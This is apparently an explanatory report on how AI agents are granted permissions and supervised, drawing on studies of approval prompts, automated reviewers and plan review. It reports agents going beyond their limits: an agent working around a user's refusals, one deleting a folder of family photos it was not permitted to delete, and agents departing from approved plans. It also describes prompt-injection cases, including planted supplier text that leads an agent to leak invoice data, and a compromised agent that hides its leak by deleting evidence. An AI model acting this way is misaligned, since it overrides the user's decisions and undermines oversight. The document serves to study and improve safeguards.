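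The full system scores better on a measure of how many permissions are removed, weighted by risk. Compared with granting everything, the departmental limits removed 27.9%, and adding the small model raised this to 84.4%. But the measure counts every removal as an improvement, even when a task needs the permission, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

The forbidden combinations added no measurable benefit to the small model. When Noyan bypassed that model, the forbidden combinations reduced risk-weighted permissions in three departments by 11.5–13.6%, but they also blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. A small firm would probably soon switch off a rule that blocked so much ordinary work.

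### "Sort out the supplier folder"

A vague request can't determine a single set of permissions, because it doesn't determine a single task. If the owner types "sort out the supplier folder", they could mean any of the following:

| Possible meaning | Rights needed besides reading the folder |
|---|---|
| Give the files consistent names | Rename files |
| Group them by supplier | Create folders and move files |
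| Remove duplicates | Delete files |
| Find invoices missing from the accounts | Read the accounts |
| Enter those invoices | Read the accounts and create bills |
| Ask suppliers for missing documents | Send email |

Once the agent has chosen an interpretation of the request and written a plan, MiniScope can find the smallest set of scopes for that plan, but it can't check whether the interpretation is right. Granting the rights for every row would cover whatever the owner meant, but would also let the agent delete contracts and email suppliers. Read access alone would be safe but wouldn't let the agent sort the files.

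Researchers at Microsoft propose *PAuth*, which would replace broad OAuth grants with permissions for a specific task, derived from the wording of the request. Surapani and colleagues warn that dividing a request into parts can be ambiguous, and that someone who manipulates the wording may obtain broader permissions than the user intended. They also note that researchers haven't agreed on how to evaluate such systems, and recommend measuring wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

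Even a precisely defined task can have several minimal sets of permissions. Each set is enough for the task, can't be reduced any further, and allows something the others don't. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, had at least two such sets, compared with 3.2% for Google's services. The tasks weren't requests from real users, so the percentages don't show how often an office would face this problem.

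In one of Xu's examples, the task is to read project details in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One scope that permits this allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something. Another allows 565, but only 61 of them change something. The first would score better under MiniScope's formula because it allows fewer operations, but an owner who mainly fears damage might prefer the second.

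Xu also asked six leading models to choose from lists that included larger sets than necessary. They picked one of the smallest sets 99.0% of the time. Yet in 22.1% of all choices, another option was no worse on any of four measures of risk and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access, though most owners would need them described in plain terms, such as "can read more" and "can change more".

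In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose letting the agent start with few permissions and borrow others for a limited time, within bounds the owner sets. Borrowing uses up a budget, with reading perhaps taking 1 unit, writing 3 and administration 9. These amounts would rise as the agent came closer to holding a dangerous combination of permissions. The agent would see them when planning and could choose a method that uses fewer units. The researchers haven't tested the idea, and the agent couldn't tell from a high charge for deletion whether the owner wants the duplicates gone.

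The owner can first give the agent read-only access to the supplier folder and ask it to list what it would rename, move, delete or enter. The owner then picks the actions they meant, and the firm grants only the rights those actions need. If the owner only wanted the files grouped by supplier, the agent doesn't need the right to delete files or send email.

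## How well people supervise an agent while it works

Even if the owner of the four-person firm grants the agent only the rights the job needs, the agent can send a supplier the wrong email, because the job includes sending email. A permission prompt can stop that email only if the owner reads the prompt, understands it and refuses. In the largest experiment on this so far, people refused about one dangerous action in seven.

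### One dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, for which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did a coding study in an environment set up for it, not on their own projects, and answered permission prompts as they worked. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved it. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour the vendor was recording.

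Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers and the reviewer disagreed 806 times.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can't explain the whole result, because testers also let through more than four in five of the early commands. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The vendor didn't explain in its announcement how it chose when to show that command. If the testers who clicked fastest were also the most likely to reach 50 prompts, that would account for part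 of the decline.

The testers were paid to complete coding tasks in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. They may reasonably have assumed that nothing there mattered, and might be more careful with a year of their own invoices. But people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while a real mistake, such as missing quotation marks, can be much harder to see.

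Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, which it published to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but points out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands.

### Approval rates do not measure how many errors people catch

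Anthropic reports that in ordinary use of Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans they are shown. This difference may mean that people check plans carefully and prompts hardly at all. However, neither percentage measures how many errors people catch, because nobody knows how many of the prompts or plans contained one.

When dangerous actions are rare, the approval rate is a poor measure of how well users catch them. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and that users refuse 3% of the harmless ones for other reasons, such as having changed their minds. A user who catches every dangerous action would approve 96.9% of all prompts, and one who catches none would approve 97.0%.

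Plan rejections are also ambiguous. The firm's owner might reject a plan that sorts the files by date because they prefer to sort by supplier, then accept a second plan without noticing that it includes "remove duplicates". Still, the 39% figure suggests that people read plans and are willing to object. A plan is probably easier to judge than a command because it describes the whole job and arrives before the work begins.

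Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about typed commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice let Claude Code do almost anything without asking.

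People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports earlier Anthropic data on Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. A turn is the work an agent does in response to one message.

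Resilient Cyber calls this a deliberate change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes that oversight changes form rather than disappearing. By contrast, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes experienced users as not intervening much more often. It isn't possible to tell from the data which view is right, because a person may interrupt an agent to correct an error or just to add a request.

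### Habituation and poor comprehension

People had trouble with security prompts long before AI agents existed. Older versions of Android listed the permissions an app wanted before the user installed it. Few users paid attention to these screens or understood them, according to a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, as summarized in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tend to accept a consent dialog out of habit if it looks like ones they have seen before.

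Research on the warnings web browsers show before opening a suspicious site is more encouraging. Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design, so people don't ignore every warning. Repeated exposure can still reduce their attention, an effect psychologists call habituation.

Habituation and poor comprehension are separate problems. Showing fewer prompts helps with habituation, in which users stop reading prompts they could understand. But it doesn't explain a command to users who may read every word of a prompt and still be unable to judge it.

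An agent's permission prompts can be very hard to understand. Zhong and colleagues reproduce one that Codex showed when they asked it to replace one word in one file. It contained a short program that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. It also included an option to allow the editing command without being asked again, although that command can change other files. Short prompts are not necessarily clearer. Approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code that file contains.

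Sometimes a permission prompt is easy to understand but leaves out a fact the user needs to make the decision. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so even an attentive user could easily approve the request.

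The researchers tested such requests on 80 unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, who each decided on twelve requests, half of them malicious. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 66 of 120 malicious requests (55%) and 110 of 120 harmless ones (92%). They took a median of 16 seconds per decision, so they probably weren't just clicking through. Volunteers who saw more information approved fewer malicious requests.

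Attackers could also exploit fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that wear users down with approval requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### How software practitioners decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people who use agents for software work how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Many questions allowed more than one answer.

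| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain more privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

These are self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share of people who have become less careful is above a third. The interviews show how this happens. One practitioner was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent. Someone with three hours to deliver some work reported reading nothing at all.

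The respondents were careful about some requests. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. They also considered whether a request made sense for the task. This seems a sensible way to decide which requests need more attention, but it depends on users recognising which commands write or delete.

Many of these professionals refuse access that office agents routinely need. In the survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and 58.9% ruled out email and other personal information. A programmer can often keep an agent inside a folder of code. But the firm's agent has to read financial documents and write to suppliers, so the owner has to grant some of this access or do the work by hand.

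An agent may try another method after a user refuses its request. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. If the firm's owner refused to let the agent change Harlow's bank details, the agent might still write the new account number in a note on Harlow's bill, where a colleague could use it.

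Practitioners supervise agents in other ways besides answering prompts. In the survey, 69.2% interrupted or redirected agents during the work and 52.3% checked the result at the end, while 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring. Some products show a running account of the agent's reasoning, but 42.1% sometimes skipped it because they lacked time, were tired or had too much to read.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

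An agent that uses a website may come across a dark pattern, a design that manipulates visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. One example is a pre-ticked box that shares the visitor's data. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a person watching the agent would prevent such manipulation.

Researchers built 16 shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern, and first ran six agents on them without supervision. Then 22 people each completed eight of the tasks alone and supervised an agent on the other eight. The agent was Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI and the best of the six. Participants watched recordings of it, not live sessions. They could pause the recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the task to signal disagreement.

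With supervision, more people avoided the manipulation on ten of the 16 sites. The rate stayed at 100% on four and fell on two. (The paper's summary reports 14 improvements, apparently counting the four ties.) But much of the improvement was due to Operator itself. Unsupervised, it avoided the manipulation on eleven sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five, which were also the sites with the worst supervised results.

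| Dark pattern on the five sites where Operator asked | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to share information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration presented as compulsory | 40% | 25% |

On these five sites, people avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average when supervising an agent, compared with 33% when working alone. This suggests that having an agent stop and ask helps, although only about eleven people faced each site in each condition. Supervisors often avoided the manipulation by abandoning the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, so they had not necessarily recognised the manipulation and the task was left unfinished.

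Supervising an agent changed what people looked at. Four participants looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed manipulation elsewhere on the page. Two others inspected only the tab the agent had opened. One participant accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then revisited the page and realised the bags might be too small. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, participants answered "no" 66% of the time after supervising and 59% after working alone.

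Participants also had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and the web page, which the screen showed side by side. Eight described switching between the two and often missing actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Working out what the agent was doing took effort that they could have put into judging the website.

Participants felt less in control when the agent chose between several reasonable options without asking them. They were happy to let it fill in forms or search through settings, but wanted to make decisions about money themselves. The recordings may have made this feeling stronger, because participants couldn't correct the agent and continue. A supervisor who could type "choose the larger bags" would have more control, but would still have to notice the size the agent chose.

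### The few studies of people without technical training

Much of the research on how people supervise agents has been done with technology workers, and studies of ordinary office users are scarce. For example, all twelve participants in one study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) worked for a large technology company.

The most relevant study is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which recruited people in the United States and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. The 113 participants in the analysis supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and payments. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond the assigned tasks. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient, the data or the amount.

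One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions put to them (40.3%). Some approvals were fairly innocent. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which a real traveller might welcome. Without that call, they approved 66 of 204 (32%). About a third let the assistant read private messages, and the same share let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

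A second group of 44 people reviewed only ten of the 18 actions because a model had already approved the other eight. Those ten included all seven actions that overreached, which people approved 46.1% of the time. Removing harmless prompts therefore didn't produce an obvious improvement, but 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue.

The third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. In total, 60% of the overreaching actions in this group went ahead. Yan couldn't establish why these people approved so many. They may have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the risk.

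Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a user is supervising well. The simulation was limited because it lasted about eleven minutes and involved no real money or messages. Yan also added people to the third group after random assignment had ended, but the results were similar without them.

In another study, *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with an agent that an attacker had already compromised. Each person did three tasks, such as handling email or choosing a job candidate. In the email task, the agent leaked private information in an automatic reply and deleted the evidence. The researchers asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, rather than having them approve each action.

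When the only safeguard was a notice at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed something, including those who were unsure. With an alert that interrupted the work, 25% did. Before the tasks, about three quarters had felt confident that they could spot problems with AI. The sample wasn't typical of the public, since 89% had a degree and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. But technical expertise didn't seem to help. With the opening notice, 6.8% of the technical experts noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others, a difference too small to mean much.

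### What an office user can expect

People stopped very different shares of harmful actions in the three studies that asked them to approve or refuse each one.

| Study | Participants | How common harmful requests were | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | Half of requests | 45% |
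| Yan, every action approved by hand | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 requests | 60% |

The studies used different prompts, tasks and definitions of harm, so their results don't show that people without technical training supervise better than testers. In the two smaller studies, participants' main activity was making decisions about the agent, and harmful requests came up so often that participants had good reason to expect another. In an office, harmful actions should be rare, and the user is probably trying to do other work. Anthropic's experiment was closer to office conditions, although its participants were handling commands on a project they didn't own.

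An office user has some advantages over those testers because the files are their own and they know what the result should look like. When participants in the study by Tang and colleagues shopped without an agent, 70% noticed and corrected a mismatch such as an extra item in their basket. The owner of the firm might also notice that an email accuses Harlow of overcharging for boxes the firm did order. But these studies provide no evidence that owning the files would help the owner spot a harmful script.

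If the agent asked before every change, the firm's job would produce 1,520 prompts. Participants who approved every action in Yan's study spent about eight seconds on each. At that speed, the owner would pass the 50th prompt in under seven minutes and need more than three hours to answer them all. The prompts for the 20 emails to suppliers would come after 1,500 others.

None of these studies followed office workers for weeks as they approved an agent's changes to their own documents and accounts. The 5% refusal rate after 50 prompts is therefore only a rough guide to how the owner would treat those last 20 emails. It comes from people who saw a different kind of prompt and had less reason to care, but who had also answered far fewer prompts than the owner would have by then.

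## Deciding when to ask and what to show

A permission prompt costs the user time whether or not anything is wrong, and it prevents harm only if the user refuses a harmful action. A designer can weigh the two with a simple rule. The agent should ask when

p × L × c > k

- p is the chance that the action will do harm.
- L is the loss if it does, leaving out whatever the user could recover afterwards.
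- c is the catch rate, the chance that the user stops a harmful action when asked.
- k is the cost of interruption, mainly the time it takes to answer.

The time lost to interruptions is the easiest to measure, because software can record how long each answer takes. Hossain and colleagues recorded medians of 16 to 39 seconds per decision, depending on the layout of the prompt. Researchers can measure the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that people stop, only by planting harmful actions among ordinary ones. It was 13.6% among Anthropic's testers, 60% when people approved every action in Yan's study, and 76% with the best prompt layout that Hossain and colleagues tested. An owner can estimate the loss of a set of files from the hours needed to rebuild it, but the loss of a supplier's goodwill is harder to estimate. The chance of harm is the least well known, since nobody has published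 how often agents do damage per task.

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people also refused 8% to 14% of harmless actions. A fuller version of the rule would include the work lost to these refusals in k.

The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) defines the value of a question as the expected improvement in the agent's result from hearing the answer, minus the burden of asking. If no answer would change what the agent does, the question can't be worth asking. For the same reason, a prompt that the user always approves is worthless, even if the action is dangerous.

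### The 1,200 files in dollars

Suppose sorting the firm's 1,200 files carries a 2% chance of a $3,000 loss, equal to 75 hours of rebuilding at $40 an hour. The expected loss is $60. If the agent asks before every move and each answer takes three seconds, the prompts take an hour and cost $40. At a catch rate of 13.6%, they reduce the expected loss by $8.16.

The firm could instead spend 60 seconds reading one summary of the planned moves, at a cost of $0.67. It could also spend five minutes (the time assumed in the table) making a restore point that recovers 95% of the loss, saving $57.

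| Safeguard | Loss prevented or recovered | Expected saving | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 prompts | 5% | $3.00 | $40.00 | −$37.00 |
| 1,200 prompts | 13.6% | $8.16 | $40.00 | −$31.84 |
| 1,200 prompts | 60% | $36.00 | $40.00 | −$4.00 |
| 1,200 prompts | 90% | $54.00 | $40.00 | $14.00 |
| One summary | 13.6% | $8.16 | $0.67 | $7.49 |
| Restore point | 95% | $57.00 | $3.33 | $53.67 |

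The prompts are worth their cost only if the owner catches at least two thirds of harmful moves. Some of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught that many, but they had a more detailed prompt and took about 33 seconds over each decision. At that speed, 1,200 prompts would take 11 hours and cost $443.

With a restore point in place, the remaining expected loss is $3. Prompting the owner about the moves then can't be worth $40, even if the owner catches everything, and the summary is worth reading only if it helps the owner catch more than 22% of the harm.

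The result is different for emails because a restore point can't recall them. Suppose each of the 20 emails to suppliers has a 2% chance of causing $200 of trouble, which is an expected loss of $4 per email. Even at a catch rate of 13.6%, a prompt saves $0.54 on average, while the 30 seconds the user spends reading it costs $0.33, so the agent should ask before sending each email.

These figures are assumptions, and the arithmetic is simplified. It covers only one kind of harm, of a fixed size. It gives the summary the same catch rate as the prompts, although a person might read one page more carefully than 1,200 boxes, or miss a bad move hidden in a total. Three seconds per prompt is also optimistic, and at the eight seconds that Yan's participants took, the prompts would cost $107. The restore point helps only if somebody notices the damage while the saved copy still exists. Even after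 accounting for these limitations, 1,200 prompts would not be a good way to protect files that the firm can restore.

### Published models of when to ask

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places checks where they minimise the total time needed to finish a task correctly. They first watched eight people supervise agents. People commonly checked the result and, if it was wrong, searched the history from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited for it to redo the rest.

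The model turns this pattern into an expected time. If the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j, the time to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error) × R(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + R(m−1)]

R(x) is the shortest expected time from step x to the end, and the sum covers every step m at which the first error could occur. The chance that the first error occurs at m is the chance that every earlier step since the last check succeeded, multiplied by the chance that step m failed. A program works backwards from the last step and picks the best next check for each starting point. In the researchers' five-step example, a user who has verified step 1 should check after steps 2, 3 and 5.

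Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community, who shopped, edited images and played a cooking game through simulated agents. The schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%) compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. It reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early, but the extra checks added 4.5% to the time when the error came late.

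This model counts only time, so a wrong email matters no more than the seconds needed to redo it. The formula is also based on checks catching 100% of errors. The researchers assumed that agents got 87.5% to 93% of steps right. For an agent that fails once in thousands of steps, the same formula would schedule very few checks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could add mandatory checks before high-stakes actions.

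*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches everything up to a set number of prompts, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further prompt, down to a floor of 20%. Turan ran the simulation on 125 programming-agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. With a capacity of 25 prompts, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about only 64% of actions let 42% through, because fewer harmless prompts used up the reviewer's attention.

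That result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and did not measure. For the firm's 1,200 moves, the curve gives an average catch rate of about 23%, so the prompts would cost $40 and save roughly $14.

In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent asks what the user wants when the expected benefit of an answer exceeds the effort of giving it. This rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in tests that included flight booking and online shopping. But an agent may estimate that benefit badly. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compares a similar rule with an agent that has a fixed limit on interruptions. With about the same number of questions, the rule scored 4.5 points lower, and its estimates of the value of the questions it approved did not correlate with a judge's ratings.

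None of these models covers all four quantities in the rule. Zhou and colleagues leave out missed errors, Turan leaves out the size of an individual loss, and the question-asking models deal with unclear requests more than with wrong actions. A designer can use them to choose how many checks to use, but still has to decide separately which actions always need one.

### Five ways to ask

A product can ask about the same job in several ways.

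| Pattern | What the owner sees when the agent sorts 1,200 files | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt per action | 1,200 separate moves | Mistakes visible only across many moves, and anything after the owner stops reading |
| Plan approval | "Sort by supplier, then by year" | Errors in carrying out the plan, and later changes to it |
| Batch approval | "Move 412 files to Invoices" | One contract among the 412 |
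| Preview without changes | Every old and new location, before anything moves | Edits that colleagues make after the preview, and steps that depend on earlier results |
| Pause before hard-to-reverse steps | Nothing until a deletion or an email | Wrong changes that look reversible, including silent errors |

Plan approval catches a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it, and users reject many plans, but they may read them superficially. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *Waypoint*. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work later.

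The researchers then built a tool, Waypoint, that divides a plan into assumptions, decisions and tests, and lets the reader comment on each. Sixteen developers used it for one task and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for another. Afterwards, the agents carried out all 32 accepted plans without supervision. They followed 31 of the 33 commitments that developers had added to the Waypoint plans and 11 of the 18 added to the ordinary ones, counting only those the researchers could assess. The two sets of commitments differed, so the gap may not be entirely due to the tool. Reviewing and revising took 18.0 minutes with Waypoint, compared with 8.2 in ordinary plan mode. Developers were more willing to let the agent proceed with Waypoint, but did no better on a short comprehension quiz.

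An accepted plan therefore doesn't guarantee what the agent will do. In one ordinary session, the agent stopped after half the planned work, yet the result passed every test of the requested behaviour. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 6,623 complaints about agents' conduct in Reddit posts. Of these, 11.5% were about agents departing from the expected course, such as an approved plan, 4.2% were about agents taking consequential actions without asking, and 1.2% were about agents asking needlessly. These shares don't show how often each problem occurs, since people may be less inclined to post about a needless question.

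An agent sometimes has to change its plan after the owner has approved it. Suppose the owner approves sorting files by supplier, and the agent then finds 80 files with no supplier name and decides to delete them as rubbish. If the product stored the approval as a list of permitted operations, such as moving files within one folder, software can block the first deletion and ask the owner again, showing only what has changed. An approval stored as a sentence wouldn't stop the deletion. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend keeping limits in place when an agent changes its plan.

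Batch approval suits repetitive work if the groups are meaningful. The user can check "412 files to Invoices" faster than 412 separate moves, especially if the product lists the least certain matches separately. A preview gives more detail and can be easy to produce for files, because software can compute the new locations without moving anything. It can also show choices the user never thought to make. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that lists its planned actions before it starts, with an editable list of decisions such as how to handle missing values. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people had noticed such decisions only after the agent had acted on them.

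Previews matter most just before an action leaves the user's control. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, nearly all participants disliked that the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. Participants who didn't want to be interrupted while the agent searched their files still wanted to confirm the email.

Pausing only before hard-to-reverse steps keeps prompts rare. Cloudscape (2025), Amazon Web Services' design system, recommends an approve-or-reject choice for a consequential action and an extra confirmation for an irreversible one. But errors also occur in work that never triggers a pause. In the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, the twelve participants could edit the agent's plan and had to approve irreversible actions. They still got a wrong result in 16 of 31 completed attempts at three web tasks,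 such as comparing the prices of aquarium passes.

For the firm's job, the owner could approve a short plan, review a grouped preview of the moves, and make a restore point before the agent starts. The agent would then move the files without prompts, stop if it needed an operation outside the plan, and show the owner each email before sending it. Some products let the user correct an action instead of only refusing it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back so that a person can change the details before the action runs. An owner who sees "twelve boxes" in an email when the order was for ten could correct the number and send the email.

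### What a prompt should show

In the best test of prompt layout, Hossain and colleagues gave four groups of 20 volunteers the same requests with different amounts of information.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
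| Exact details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last layout shows the restriction in the user's own words, the exact file and recipient, and the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. In the example of the auditor who should get only totals, it shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, with links to the steps that support this. The reader decides whether that breaks the restriction.

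Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from rearranging it could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from about 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, volunteers with either of the two fullest layouts approved 7 of 30 harmful requests.

The best layout took 17 seconds longer than the short description, or $0.19 at $40 an hour, and raised the catch rate from 45% to 76%. As a rough guide, the rule therefore makes the longer prompt worthwhile when the expected loss from the action exceeds about $0.61. An email to a supplier, at $4, meets that threshold, but a single file move, at $0.05, does not. Catch rates would probably be lower in an office, because harmful requests would be rarer there than in the experiment, where they made up half of the total.

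The wording of a permission request can also push people towards a worse decision. Theobald's *The power of words* (2025) reports research on phone apps in which wording often affected whether people allowed a request. Help Net Security's *AI vs. you* describes an experiment in which people often moved towards a model's judgment after reading its reasoning, and sometimes supported an unsafe decision as a result. A prompt should therefore not lead with the agent's argument for its own action. It should describe the action's results, because, as Chromium's *You Probably Don’t Need a Permission Prompt* points out, users think about what a permission lets them do rather than about technical capabilities.

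For an office user, a usable prompt needs five things:

- the exact files or recipients, with the full list one click away
- the number of items affected
- the state before and after the action
- whatever the user cannot undo
- a safer way to get the same result

Suppose the agent is removing duplicates from the "Sorting" folder and asks permission to run this command:

`find Sorting -type f -iname "*copy*" -delete`

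The command deletes every file with "copy" in its name, including files in subfolders. A non-technical owner could guess from "copy" and "delete" that it removes duplicates, and would probably approve it. A better prompt might read:

> **Permanently delete 37 files from "Sorting"?**
>
> All 37 have "copy" in their names. 31 are identical to another file in the folder. **6 have no duplicate, including "Harlow contract signed copy.pdf".**
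>
> Files now: 1,200. Files afterwards: 1,163.
>
> These files will not go to the Trash, and there is no restore point.
>
> **[Move the 31 duplicates to a "Review" folder] [Show all 37 files] [Cancel] [Delete all 37]**

Ordinary software has to supply these facts by comparing the files, because an agent that mistook the contract for a duplicate would repeat the mistake in its description. The approval should cover only those 37 files. If a colleague adds another "copy" before the owner approves, the product should leave that file alone or ask again.

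### Cowork's deletion prompt and Chrome's plans

Cowork's deletion prompt fits the rule well, because permanent deletions should be rare and can be harmful. Anthropic requires the user to select "Allow" before Claude can permanently delete files, although computer use bypasses this protection. The prompt still depends on the user's judgment. In Yan's study, 59% of the people who had set a rule requiring the agent to ask about deletions approved the needless deletion of the old timesheet.

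The agent's actions also have to match the permission it was given. Nick Davidov agreed to let an agent delete temporary Office files, and it deleted a folder of family photographs. If the permission prompt had been tied to an exact list of files, software could have blocked the other deletions.

Anthropic advises switching to manual approval when a task involves sensitive files or accounts, when the user is trying a new tool or site, or when mistakes would be hard to undo. All three apply the first time the firm enters its invoices. Approving every action manually would bring back the long series of prompts, so the owner could use manual approval only for the session that writes to suppliers.

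Claude's Chrome extension offers plan approval only in its older side panel. If the user selects manual approval there, Claude lists the websites it wants to use and the approach it will take, and the user can approve the plan or click "Make changes". According to Anthropic, Claude then works independently within the plan and asks permission before departing from it. A list of websites is easy to check, but it limits where Claude works more than what it does there. For example, Claude could enter 1,540 instead of 1,450 on an approved accounting site without departing from the plan.

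The newer panel, which runs as a Cowork session, has no plan to approve, so users who move to it lose their only chance to review the whole job before it starts. The default is automatic approval. In manual mode, Claude may ask a question or two and then requests approval for each action. Max and Team subscribers already have this panel, and Anthropic is extending it to Pro.

Both panels prohibit some actions whatever the user has approved, including purchases, creating accounts, changing system files and permanent deletions such as emptying the trash. Anthropic also prohibits Claude from carrying out instructions found in emails or web pages, but this works only if Claude recognises that they didn't come from the user. A ban on permanent deletion is simpler and doesn't rely on a tired person reading a prompt. The owner has to empty the trash by hand, which takes a few seconds.

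## Having a second model approve actions

Answering every approval prompt in the firm's job would take the owner more than three hours. An automated reviewer answers them for the owner, so it can be worth using even if it misses many harmful or unauthorised actions. In published tests, these reviewers missed anywhere from under 1% to 93% of such actions. The range is wide mainly because the tests measured different things.

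### How Anthropic's auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that screens actions according to their type.

1. Claude proposes a tool call. Claude Code lets it read and search files without review. It also lets Claude edit files inside the project folder, because programmers can check those edits in Git.
2. Most other calls go to the reviewer, including typed commands, web requests, connector calls and changes outside the project folder. The reviewer sees the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the results of the calls.
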